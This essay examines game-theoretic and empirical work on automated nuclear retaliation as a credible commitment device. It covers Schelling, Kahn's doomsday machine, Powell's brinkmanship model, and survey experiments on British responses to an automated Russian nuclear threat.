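# Military autonomy as a credible commitment device

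## What makes a threat credible, and what would a machine add?

In the study of international conflict, a commitment device is an arrangement by which a state removes or penalizes its own option to back down later. Since about 1960, strategists have discussed an extreme version, a machine that detects an attack and starts the retaliation with no further human decision. The reasoning is that an enemy who doubts that a president would order a ruinous counterattack might not doubt that a computer would launch one. The idea began with nuclear weapons, and later writers have extended it to autonomous conventional weapons and automated responses in cyberspace.

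Coercion is the use of threats to get one's way without fighting. Its theorists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act or undo an act. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, a study of automated nuclear threats, report general agreement that compellence is harder, partly because a government that gives in to it does so publicly. A threat may be to punish an attacker or to make the attack fail, which is called denial. Automatic retaliation is a form of punishment, and a threat of punishment deters only if it is credible, meaning that its target believes the threatener will, or may well, carry it out.

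Some threats are credible without special measures. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), observes that no one seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, whereas Frenchmen did doubt that the United States would use its missiles to defend France. The doubt was reasonable once the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive a first attack and strike back. As Reiter (2025) explains in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the American public would not pay for an army on the scale of the Second World War, so in 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced "massive retaliation", a threat of general nuclear war in answer to even minor aggression against allies. If such aggression had come, the United States would have had to choose between a suicidal war and surrender, and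 its enemies could guess that it would prefer surrender.

### The basic game

A small game shows the difficulty. An attacker can seize something from a defender, who has threatened to retaliate with a blow that would devastate both. The attacker moves first. If it attacks, the defender chooses whether to retaliate. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
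| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −10 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −100 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting at the last decision and working back. Once the attack has happened, the defender loses 10 if it concedes and 100 if it retaliates, so it concedes. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because it expects to gain 10 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The threat fails even though retaliation would have made the attacker lose ten times what it stood to gain. Bigger weapons would not help, because raising both sides' losses from retaliation to 1,000 would give the defender even more reason to concede.

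Now suppose the defender installs a machine that retaliates against any attack, and the attacker knows it. The attacker gets 0 if it stays at home and −100 if it attacks, so it stays at home. The defender is 10 points better off than before, despite having fewer options, and no retaliation takes place. Schelling (1956) stated the principle in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

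The attacker also need not be certain of retaliation to be deterred. When retaliation would do very large harm, a small perceived chance of it is enough. If the attacker puts that chance at *p*, the expected value of attacking is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The example makes generous assumptions about the machine. The attacker knows that it exists and that nobody can stop it, and the machine recognises every attack and never mistakes anything else for one. The example also assumes that the two sides meet only once, which rules out reputation, the usual reason for carrying out a painful threat. Schelling considered reputation a real source of commitment, because a state may fight over something small to make its next threat believable. But that motive is weak when carrying out the threat would leave the state mostly destroyed.

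### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

Schelling's essay is about bargaining in general, and its plainest example is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay as much as $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets the lower price by openly and irreversibly changing his own incentives.

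Schelling recognized a weakness in the bet, which is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from it. The temptation to undo a commitment is stronger with deterrent threats, because both sides would rather forget a threat once it has failed. Retaliation can no longer prevent the attack, and the commitment is the only remaining reason to retaliate. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment or discretion. A programmed response follows that advice literally. His footnotes include simpler mechanical examples, such as the time lock on a bank vault and a truck with a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. These work because a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the door.

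The commitment also has to be conditional. Schelling's essay includes a two-player game with the same structure as the one above, and he points out that the threatener gains nothing by fixing his move in advance. The threatener must bind himself to one move if the other side transgresses and to a different move if it does not. A machine's threat therefore depends on it reliably holding fire in peacetime as well as striking after a transgression, because an attacker that expects to be hit whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

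*The Art of Commitment* uses the older military example of a burned bridge. An enemy may advance on an army with a bridge behind it, expecting the army to retreat, but if the army has burned the bridge, the enemy has to decide what to do about opponents who can only resist. Xenophon, threatened with an attack, placed his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine. Chiang Kai-shek moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where they would have been extremely difficult to evacuate under fire, and so committed himself, and with him the United States, to its defence. In each case the committed side leaves its opponent with the "last clear chance", the legal term for the final opportunity to avoid a collision.

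In the 1956 essay, a driver does the same by speeding up until he cannot stop. Schwartz and Horowitz use the now-standard version, from the game of chicken, in which two cars race toward each other and whoever swerves loses. One driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, which wins only if the other driver sees it in time and can still steer.

Schelling was cautious about applying this to machines or anything like them. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that such displays can impress, but he did not want American deterrence to depend on a similar ritual. He wrote that a government that really could arrange to have no choice would not be crazy to do so, if it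 could be sure that the Soviets understood the consequences and had control over themselves. But he thought it would be hard to make anyone believe the arrangement, because the Soviets would still suspect that the Americans would reconsider. His best-known alternative, the threat that leaves something to chance, requires a state only to raise the risk of a war that neither side fully controls.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

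The standard terms for these manoeuvres came later, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), which distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the penalty their own public will impose if they threaten and then back down. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops.

These have different effects in the basic game. Suppose that conceding after a public threat carries a political penalty. The defender's payoff is still −100 for retaliating, but it is now −10 minus the penalty for conceding, so any penalty above 90 makes retaliation the better choice and the threat credible. If the defender instead spends 50 on mobilisation beforehand, the payoffs are −60 for conceding and −150 for retaliating. The gap is still 90, so the defender still concedes.

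Sunk costs work only when the attacker is unsure what kind of defender it faces. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) starts from the fact that no government can see directly how much another values the thing in dispute, so irresolute states have a strong incentive to imitate resolute ones. Suppose one defender has the payoffs above, and a tougher one would lose 150 by conceding but only 100 by fighting, and so would fight. If the attacker assumes that everyone is bluffing, it attacks both. The irresolute defender would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid an attack, and the tougher one up to 100. Only the tougher one would carry out a mobilisation that costs 50, so the attacker can tell from it which defender it faces. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment, in which a state ties its hands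 and so changes what it will do, and signalling, in which it sinks costs and so reveals what it was already prepared to do.

Many real measures do some of each. A tripwire force is a contingent too small to win but placed where an attack must kill its members. It costs money and risks lives from the day it arrives, and it makes staying out of the war politically harder once those soldiers are dead.

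Automatic retaliation is the extreme form of hand-tying because it removes the option of backing down, which audience costs only discourage. Reiter groups it with other tools that Schelling and others described, including brinkmanship, alliance treaties, tripwires and leaders who seem mad. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the other tools still leave a person to decide whether to launch, however much a leader has staked on the threat, and that person can see that launching would be ruinous. By contrast, a computer program gives that ruin no weight unless its designers have written it in. The money a state spends on such a system is also a sunk cost, but in the basic game the deterrent effect does not depend on it.

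### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage *Air Force Magazine* later reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that someone could build, for about $10 billion, a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its owner buries it, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connects it to a computer that receives reports from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device and destroys the Earth.

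Kahn, who called his devices "almost caricaturized", described two more. The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the threat to lesser offences. The United States gives the machine's computer full information about world affairs, publishes a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and announces that any violation will end the world. The Homicide Pact Machine automatically destroys only the two combatants if deterrence fails. The machine in the basic game, which makes each side lose 100, is closest to this last one.

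*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a digest of Kahn's writings, lists his six requirements for a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is frightening, inexorable and persuasive almost by definition. At $10 billion, it would also have been cheap, about a fifth of the yearly American defence budget that Schelling cites a few years later. Kahn was prepared to call it the ideal deterrent against a direct attack, "barring such things as coding errors".

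Kahn still rejected the device because it removed human control. He argued that it makes deterrence as likely to work as anything could, but that if deterrence fails, it kills too many people and does so too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. The payoffs of the basic game show roughly how much risk is acceptable. The defender loses 10 for certain without a machine, but with one it loses 100 whenever the machine fires, whether through an attacker's misjudgment or a sensor error. The machine is therefore worth having only if the chance of firing is below one in ten. If the loss were a million instead of 100, as a crude stand-in for the death of everyone, the tolerable chance would fall to one in 100,000.

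He also objected to a version without the computer, in which leaders would decide whether to set off the device. A few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the world, and he doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions to give it to them. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodation to the point of surrender. He had once worried that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for the device, but he found that the idea revolted everyone.

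Kahn's case rested partly on the governments of 1960. Both superpowers had much to lose and were content to avoid excessive risks, so neither would build a Doomsday Machine. Kahn did not assume that every state would be so cautious. In a passage that Wohlstetter collects, Kahn warns about states rich and skilled enough for advanced weapons yet desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything. The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine was also flawed because the Soviets would rush to build their own, and each side's code would presumably begin by forbidding the other to have one.

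### What Dr. Strangelove added

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the device famous. In a passage published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, writes that Kubrick discussed the device with Kahn and took its name and concept from him. According to Reiter, Kubrick also recruited Schelling as an adviser. In the film, the machine belongs to the Soviet Union. Slate describes it as some 50 hydrogen bombs jacketed in cobalt, which go off automatically if sensors detect a nuclear attack on Russian soil.

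Strangelove's speech to the president is still the usual statement of the theory. Reiter quotes it, as do Schwartz and Horowitz. Strangelove says the machine is convincing because its automatic and irrevocable process "rules out human meddling". The film's plot raises two objections that he doesn't mention. The Soviet leader has switched the machine on before telling anyone, so it has deterred nobody, and an American commander acting without presidential authority orders the attack that sets it off.

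The rogue commander is a more serious problem for the theory than the joke suggests. The basic game treats the attacker as a single decision-maker who compares 0 with −100 and holds back. A commander who has slipped his government's control may not make that comparison, and an accident involves no comparison at all. The machine can't deter either one, and it turns a loss of 10 into a loss of 100. Schelling's proviso about the Soviets having control over themselves covers this situation.

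### Will, ability and the place of the human

Both the game and the film concern a failure of will, in which a defender could strike back but might prefer not to. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn wrote that once a president's anger had cooled enough for him to think, he would see that nothing could undo the damage, and he might consider it wiser to salvage what was left than to take revenge.

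Retaliation can also fail because a country is unable to carry it out. Its leaders may be dead or cut off from their forces, or the attack may have destroyed its weapons. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter built his analysis of deterrence on this problem. He argued that a country can rely only on the forces it would have left after a first strike, so the forces it has beforehand are little proof that it can retaliate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* endorses this argument.

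An attacker cares about the chance that the defender will be both able and willing to retaliate. Suppose that the defender has a 10 per cent chance of being able to respond after a surprise attack and, if able, a 50 per cent chance of being willing. The chance of retaliation is then 5 per cent, short of the 9 per cent that the basic game requires. A system that can still transmit orders after the capital is destroyed might raise ability to 90 per cent, and the chance of retaliation to 45 per cent. But if the defender is certain to be able and only 5 per cent likely to be willing, bunkers, submarines and emergency radio links will not help. The two problems call for different machines, and the arguments for those machines are easily confused. Schwartz and Horowitz report that optimists about automation worry that hypersonic missiles leave too little time to respond, which is a concern about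 ability. Schwartz and Horowitz's own theory, that a computer makes a reckless nuclear threat more believable, is about will.

The defect a system repairs depends on what people can still do once it is running. Engineers and lawyers commonly distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine may detect, recommend and prepare, but it acts only when a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

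Only a machine with no human in or on the loop matches the one that prevented the attack in the basic game. If a person is in the loop, the defender must again choose between payoffs of −10 and −100. A system with a person in the loop can still improve the defender's ability to carry out the threat, by keeping someone alive and connected to make the choice. The usual example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on a launch order after the leadership had been destroyed.

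A human on the loop, who supervises the machine and can veto its response, is a more awkward case. If the supervisors survive the attack and have time to act, they face the same choice as before and will stop the machine, so an attacker who knows this will not fear it. If they are dead, the machine fires, which restores the ability to retaliate but leaves the will to do so unchanged. The veto may also be unreliable, because the response is too fast or the communications link too weak. Any safety engineer would want to fix that defect, but it makes the threat more credible. In the basic game, an attacker should hold back once it puts the chance of the veto failing above 1 in 11.

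Even with nobody in or on the loop, Schwartz and Horowitz point out, people would have to design the system and activate it, and political leaders may be loath to do either. A government reluctant to retaliate would still have to decide to switch the machine on, knowing that it could not change its mind later. Reiter doubts that many would, because in his reading of the Cold War, states avoided tying their hands for fear of being dragged into the wrong war.

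## How does automatic retaliation differ from a deliberately created risk of war?

A government that would never choose nuclear war can still make one more likely. It can send troops into a disputed city, put bombers on alert or stop another country's ships at sea, and any of these moves might start a chain of events that neither side can halt. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that this danger can itself work as a threat, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". It avoids the problem in the basic game because nobody has to decide to start a ruinous war after the attack has happened. Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such a threat.

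Schelling described brinkmanship as two enemies roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper further down. If one takes a few steps down, he may slip however hard he tries not to and drag the other with him. The other can end the danger for both of them by giving in. Schelling rejected the usual image, in which one threatens to jump off a cliff, because the enemy knows that he won't jump.

A deliberately created risk of war works only if the other side is unsure about events, and not merely about the threatener's preferences. A leader who says only that he may retaliate admits that the choice is still his, and the other side can guess what he would choose. Schelling found better sources of uncertainty in the ordinary workings of government. Warnings are ambiguous, officers act on delegated authority, and a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room.

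### Powell's auction of risk

The political scientist Robert Powell presents a simple formal model of brinkmanship in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003). Each side decides how long to hold out in a crisis, and the longer the crisis lasts, the more likely it is to end in a nuclear exchange. Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear exchange it would accept to prevail. If the state's payoffs are *w* for winning, −*s* for submitting and −*d* for a nuclear exchange, its resolve is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

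Suppose the attacker in the basic game has seized the prize, and the defender responds by raising the risk of war until one of them gives way. The attacker gets 10 by keeping the prize, 0 by withdrawing and −100 in a war, so its resolve is 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent, the same 1 in 11 that would have deterred it from attacking. The defender gets 0 if the attacker withdraws, −10 if it concedes and −100 in a war, so its resolve is 10/100, or 10 per cent. At that risk its expected loss is 10, the same as it would lose by conceding.

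The defender therefore has to create a risk above 9.1 per cent, and it would accept up to 10 per cent if it were sure that the attacker would then withdraw. That window is less than one percentage point wide, and no government can measure the danger of a crisis that finely. Schelling imagined a country exposing its enemy and itself to a 1 per cent chance of disaster every week. After ten weeks, the total risk would be 9.6 per cent, which is too much for the attacker but just acceptable to the defender. After eleven weeks, it would be 10.5 per cent, which is too much for both.

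Even this narrow window depends on the attacker's payoff falling 110 points from victory to war while the defender's falls only 100. The window widens when the defender cares more about the prize than the attacker does, and closes when the attacker cares more.

| Change to the basic game | Largest risk the attacker accepts | Largest risk the defender accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 10% |
| Defender would lose 20 by conceding | 9.1% | 20% |
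| Attacker would gain 20 | 16.7% | 10% |
| Each side has only 1 at stake | 0.99% | 1% |
| War costs each side 1,000 | 0.99% | 1% |

A defender with 20 to lose has a comfortable margin. If the attacker has 20 to gain, it can outlast the defender, so deliberately creating a risk of war helps the aggressor. When the prize is smaller or war would be worse, the defender needs to create only a tiny risk but has almost no room for error.

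If both governments knew these figures, there would be no crisis, because the less resolute one would know it was going to lose and would give way before running any risk. Powell concludes that a crisis can occur only when there is real doubt about which side is more resolute. He compares crises to an auction in which each side bids an amount of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk that the lower bidder offered, since the crisis lasts until the less resolute side drops out. In one example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It stops far short of its limit because holding out longer adds danger without guaranteeing that the other side will quit.

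The only choice in this model is when to quit. Powell's later *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off between power and risk, in which using more military force also makes escalation more likely. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

### How the two threats compare

Automatic retaliation gives the attacker the last human decision, whereas in a brinkmanship crisis both sides keep deciding whether to back down. Either side can therefore still get out of the crisis, but the attacker also has a reason to wait and see whether the defender backs down first.

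Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that a leader still has to choose how to respond to a stray plane or an unauthorised shot, so chance does not remove the human decision. They see the danger in the leaders themselves, who may act out of anger or humiliation, or because they have misread the enemy. If they are right, brinkmanship depends on the same human unpredictability that automatic retaliation is supposed to remove.

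A government can raise or lower a created risk by degrees. In Schelling's example, a driver held at gunpoint by a hitchhiker speeds up until the danger of a crash persuades the hitchhiker to throw the gun out of the window. If the car were safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver would have no usable threat. Being able to adjust the risk matters most for compellence. To make an enemy leave territory it holds, a government often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the enemy complies. A government might start a small risk of catastrophe for that purpose, but none would start a certain catastrophe.

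A threat can also be fully automatic and still leave something to chance. Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war. The odds on the wheel set the size of the threat. The box runs until the enemy meets the owner's demands, and the owner cannot stop it, even after second thoughts. Schelling added that the more automatic the mechanism is, the less reason the enemy has to prolong the danger by testing the owner's nerve.

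The size of the threat matters most when deterrence fails. If an attack comes anyway, the defender loses 100 with a machine that always retaliates, but only about 18 on average with a device that retaliates 1 time in 11, because in the other ten cases it loses only the prize. Under Schelling's formula for what he called a fractional threat, these payoffs make a 1-in-11 threat worthwhile if its chance of failure is no more than 55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for certain retaliation. The comparison assumes that the weaker threat fails no more often than the stronger one, which Schelling recognised as a special assumption. An attacker who values the prize slightly more than the defender supposed will ignore a 1-in-11 chance of retaliation but might have been deterred by certain retaliation.

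Created risk also suits small stakes better than automatic retaliation does. To protect something worth 1 instead of 10, a defender should accept a retaliation machine only if the chance of its firing is below 1 in 100. Schelling doubted that it was wise to threaten massive retaliation over provocations such as radar jamming or sabotage, and suggested considering a small shared risk of general war instead. The risk still has to be large enough to deter. He mentions a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war if the enemy goes ahead, which in the basic game would stop an attacker with 5 to gain but not one with 10.

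### When the machine is unreliable

A real automatic system might also fire when nobody has attacked. Schelling compared this to a watchdog that sometimes bites people who are not trespassing. The owner of such a system intends it to respond with certainty to an attack, but it also creates a risk of war when there is no attack.

That extra risk does not strengthen deterrence by itself. An attacker compares its prospects from attacking and from holding back, and a machine prone to mistakes makes holding back less safe. If *q* is the chance of a mistaken launch, the attacker expects to lose 100*q* by holding back, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises from 1/11 to (1 + 10*q*)/11. If *q* is 5 per cent, the required chance is 13.6 per cent. A machine that nearly always retaliates when attacked easily meets that requirement, but the defender also bears the 5 per cent risk of a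 mistaken launch.

The risk of a mistake puts pressure on an enemy if mistakes become more likely in a crisis. Schelling expected the chance of inadvertent war to rise with tension, because forces on alert can act quickly and each side fears that the other may strike first. If a machine misfires more readily under those conditions, an enemy raises the risk by provoking a crisis and lowers it by backing off, as in brinkmanship. Schelling noted that this kind of threat can exist whether or not anyone intends it. But the machine's owner has less control over the risk than a government that has sent troops somewhere. If the owner can reduce the risk only by switching the machine off, doing so also gives up the commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz treat automation as a tool of brinkmanship both because it ties the owner's hands and because it adds risk.

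### Has created risk coerced anyone?

Schelling thought that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, and he suggested that fear of a wider war may have restrained China or the Soviet Union over Quemoy. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a brinkmanship model of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and their results suggest that the crisis came very close to war.

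Reiter (2025) denies in *Brinkmanship*, a chapter of his book on tied hands, that states practise brinkmanship at all. He finds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and that in the few exceptions no state had created the risk deliberately to make a commitment credible. In the book's introduction, he adds that fear of such escalation has almost never won a concession. He also denies that brinkmanship kept China from invading Taiwan in 1954 or in 1958, the year of the Quemoy crisis.

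The scarcity of accidental wars is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. If each of twenty crises had carried the 1.5 per cent risk in Powell's illustration, the chance of all of them passing without war would be about 74 per cent. At 9.1 per cent each, it would be 15 per cent. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against large, repeated gambles than against small ones. Schelling similarly pointed out that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the game safer. According to Powell, states' caution does not count against the theory either, since his model assumes that they dislike raising the risk and do so only when backing down seems worse.

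Reiter also argues from what leaders intended, and on this point the historian Marc Trachtenberg disagrees with him about Cuba. In a 1985 article that Powell quotes, Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without anyone coldly deciding to start it, and that they were willing to accept some risk of it. He also concluded that "the risk of war was consciously manipulated" to affect Soviet options, which is very nearly a definition of brinkmanship.

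The incidents of the Cuban missile crisis offer evidence both for and against the danger of inadvertent war. Pauly and McDermott recount that an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and several false warnings of missiles occurred. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, citing the United States' decision to hold off retaliating for the lost plane. But this restraint shows only that Washington controlled its own response, when Moscow had not controlled the men who fired. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, treats organisational malfunction as a potential cause of inadvertent nuclear war, because people at many levels of both militaries could affect events.

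On Cuba, then, Reiter has a good case that leaders were able to pull back, but a weaker one that nobody used the danger deliberately. He can draw on Soviet records that were closed in 1985, but those records are unlikely to overturn a finding about what American officials believed and intended.

Reiter's argument is easier to make for Berlin. He argues that when Soviet aircraft flew dangerously close to Western ones during the blockade crisis of 1948, the Soviet Union was not trying to create a risk of war. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Summer of ’61* describes how American and Soviet tanks faced each other at the city's checkpoints in 1961 until Kennedy and Khrushchev decided to de-escalate and the tanks withdrew metre by metre. The withdrawal looks like careful control, but it also fits Powell's model, in which states back away once the danger grows too great, so it does not settle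 the argument on its own. That depends on whether either leader sent tanks to frighten the other with the chance of an accident. Schelling had suggested in 1960 that an armoured column sent to Berlin could work this way, but his suggestion is not evidence of Kennedy's motive.

A show of force can also succeed for ordinary military reasons. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional operation that would succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds the state has set for itself. The risk of nuclear war is then a drawback that the state tries to limit. Schelling also allowed for this possibility. It is therefore hard to attribute a success to deliberately created risk merely because troops moved and the other side gave way.

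The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann doubt the value of nuclear coercion more generally. In *Standoffs*, a chapter on crisis bargaining, they argue that nuclear weapons "fall short as instruments of coercion" and have limited use in conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence, in statistics or case studies, that the weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the difficulty of making offensive nuclear threats believable, so their finding is a greater problem for an aggressor who hopes to profit from creating a risk of war than for a state defending its territory. The finding also leaves open whether automation would help, because automation is meant to make threats more credible, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that there are no historical data on automated systems in nuclear coercion.

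## Do people give way more often to an automated threat?

There are no historical cases of an automated nuclear threat, so the evidence on whether people would yield to one comes from surveys. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). Their scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that the United Kingdom is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin announces that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries.

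The threat came in two versions. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Russia's artificial intelligence would launch by itself if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In this version, respondents read that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision", and that the agencies had confirmed the system was on.

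Russia is the aggressor, so the scenario tests the kind of offensive threat for which Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are poorly suited. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the scenario to the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. They leave open whether Putin's threat is deterrence, because he wants to stop NATO from acting, or compellence, because he wants NATO to abandon a promise it has already made.

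They registered six hypotheses in advance. They expected automation to make people think nuclear use more likely if NATO crossed the line, and to make them more willing to back down. They also expected it to have disadvantages for the threatener, by making people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. The sixth hypothesis was that people would think Russia more likely to use nuclear weapons by mistake.

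| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Wording on who decides | Computer or Putin | Omitted | Omitted |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
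| Effect on support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Effect on perceived risk of an accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

### The two public samples

In the first study, automation made the threat more believable and more effective. Among people who read the automated version, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. But support for crossing it stayed between 42 and 47 per cent, a fall of at most five points, so some of the extra strong opponents must be people who would otherwise have been neutral or mildly opposed.

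The second study dropped the sentence about who makes the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. A later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), reports a rise of over 13 points in belief in the threat among more than 1,000 members of the public, which appears to come from this second study. If so, the blunt statement that a computer would decide was not what convinced people in the first study.

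The accident result complicates the explanation for why people gave way. NATO is in the attacker's position in the basic game, comparing crossing the line with holding back. A rise of 12.3 percentage points in the chance of retaliation makes crossing worse by 110 × 0.123, or about 13.5. But respondents also thought an accident more likely if NATO respected the line, and a rise of 13 points in that risk makes holding back worse by 100 × 0.13, or 13. These effects nearly cancel out, so on those payoffs automation gave NATO almost no new reason to stay out of Estonia, but strong opposition to intervening nearly doubled.

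Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. As with other created risks, this works only if backing down reduces the danger, but Russia might leave the system on even after NATO backed down.

Respondents may not have made this comparison. In *Out of the Loop*, the preprint of the same research, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) estimate that the belief that retaliation would follow accounts for just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line. Such estimates rest on strong assumptions, but this one suggests that most of the effect could have other causes, including dread of a computer with nuclear weapons.

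### The MPs

The MPs reacted differently from the public, though Schwartz and Horowitz had some reason to expect the same reaction. They cite a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 paired experiments, which found that elites and ordinary people generally respond to experimental treatments in the same way. Automation made the MPs about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a net change of ten or eleven people in a group of 117. But their estimates of the chance of nuclear use were almost the same under both threats, averaging 38.5 per cent for the human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one, according to the preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz. Their estimates of the risk of an accident were also close, at 26.3 and 28.2 per cent.

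The MPs' figure of 39 per cent is oddly low. They had read that Russia's system would launch automatically and that intelligence agencies had confirmed it was running. Anyone who fully accepted this should have put the chance of a launch much closer to 100 per cent. The MPs may have doubted that the system would work, or assumed that Putin could still stop it, which their version of the wording did not rule out. Either way, most of them were not picturing the machine in the basic game, which always retaliates, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would respond to a machine they were sure would fire.

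Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why the MPs gave way more often to the automated threat even though they found it no more believable. The first is that an MP might think both threats equally likely to be carried out but be less sure of that estimate for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if he probably does not exist, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite.

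The wager does not fit the result. If nuclear war counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it is enough to justify backing down, and the MPs already saw a 38.5 per cent chance under the human-controlled threat, so they should have backed down from both threats. Uncertainty alone does not explain the result either, because an ordinary expected-value calculation gives a shaky estimate of 39 per cent the same weight as a firm one. The explanation also has to assume that MPs dislike unknown odds more than known ones. This is plausible, since many people do, but the MPs were asked only about the chance of nuclear use, support for crossing the line and the risk of an accident, and not about how confident they were in their answers.

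Another possibility is that the MPs expected an automated launch to be worse, even if it was no more likely. They estimated the chance that Russia would use "at least one" nuclear weapon, so an MP who feared that a computer would keep firing, or that nobody could negotiate a halt after the first explosion, could give 39 per cent both times and still be keener to avoid the automated version. This explanation would keep the first one's idea that people can't bargain with a machine. Researchers could test it in a follow-up study by asking respondents how many weapons they expected Russia to use.

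The second explanation is political cover. MPs may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. There is good evidence that politicians consider public opinion on nuclear questions. *Atomic Responsiveness* describes a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), these officials were more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a non-nuclear enemy when they learned that the public supported one. But that experiment was about using nuclear weapons, while the MPs were deciding whether to yield to a nuclear threat. The public's own answers also weaken this explanation, because automation did not significantly increase willingness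 to back down in the second public study, which used the same wording as the MPs' study. MPs who expected the public to forgive a retreat more readily would have been relying on an effect that the survey did not reliably find.

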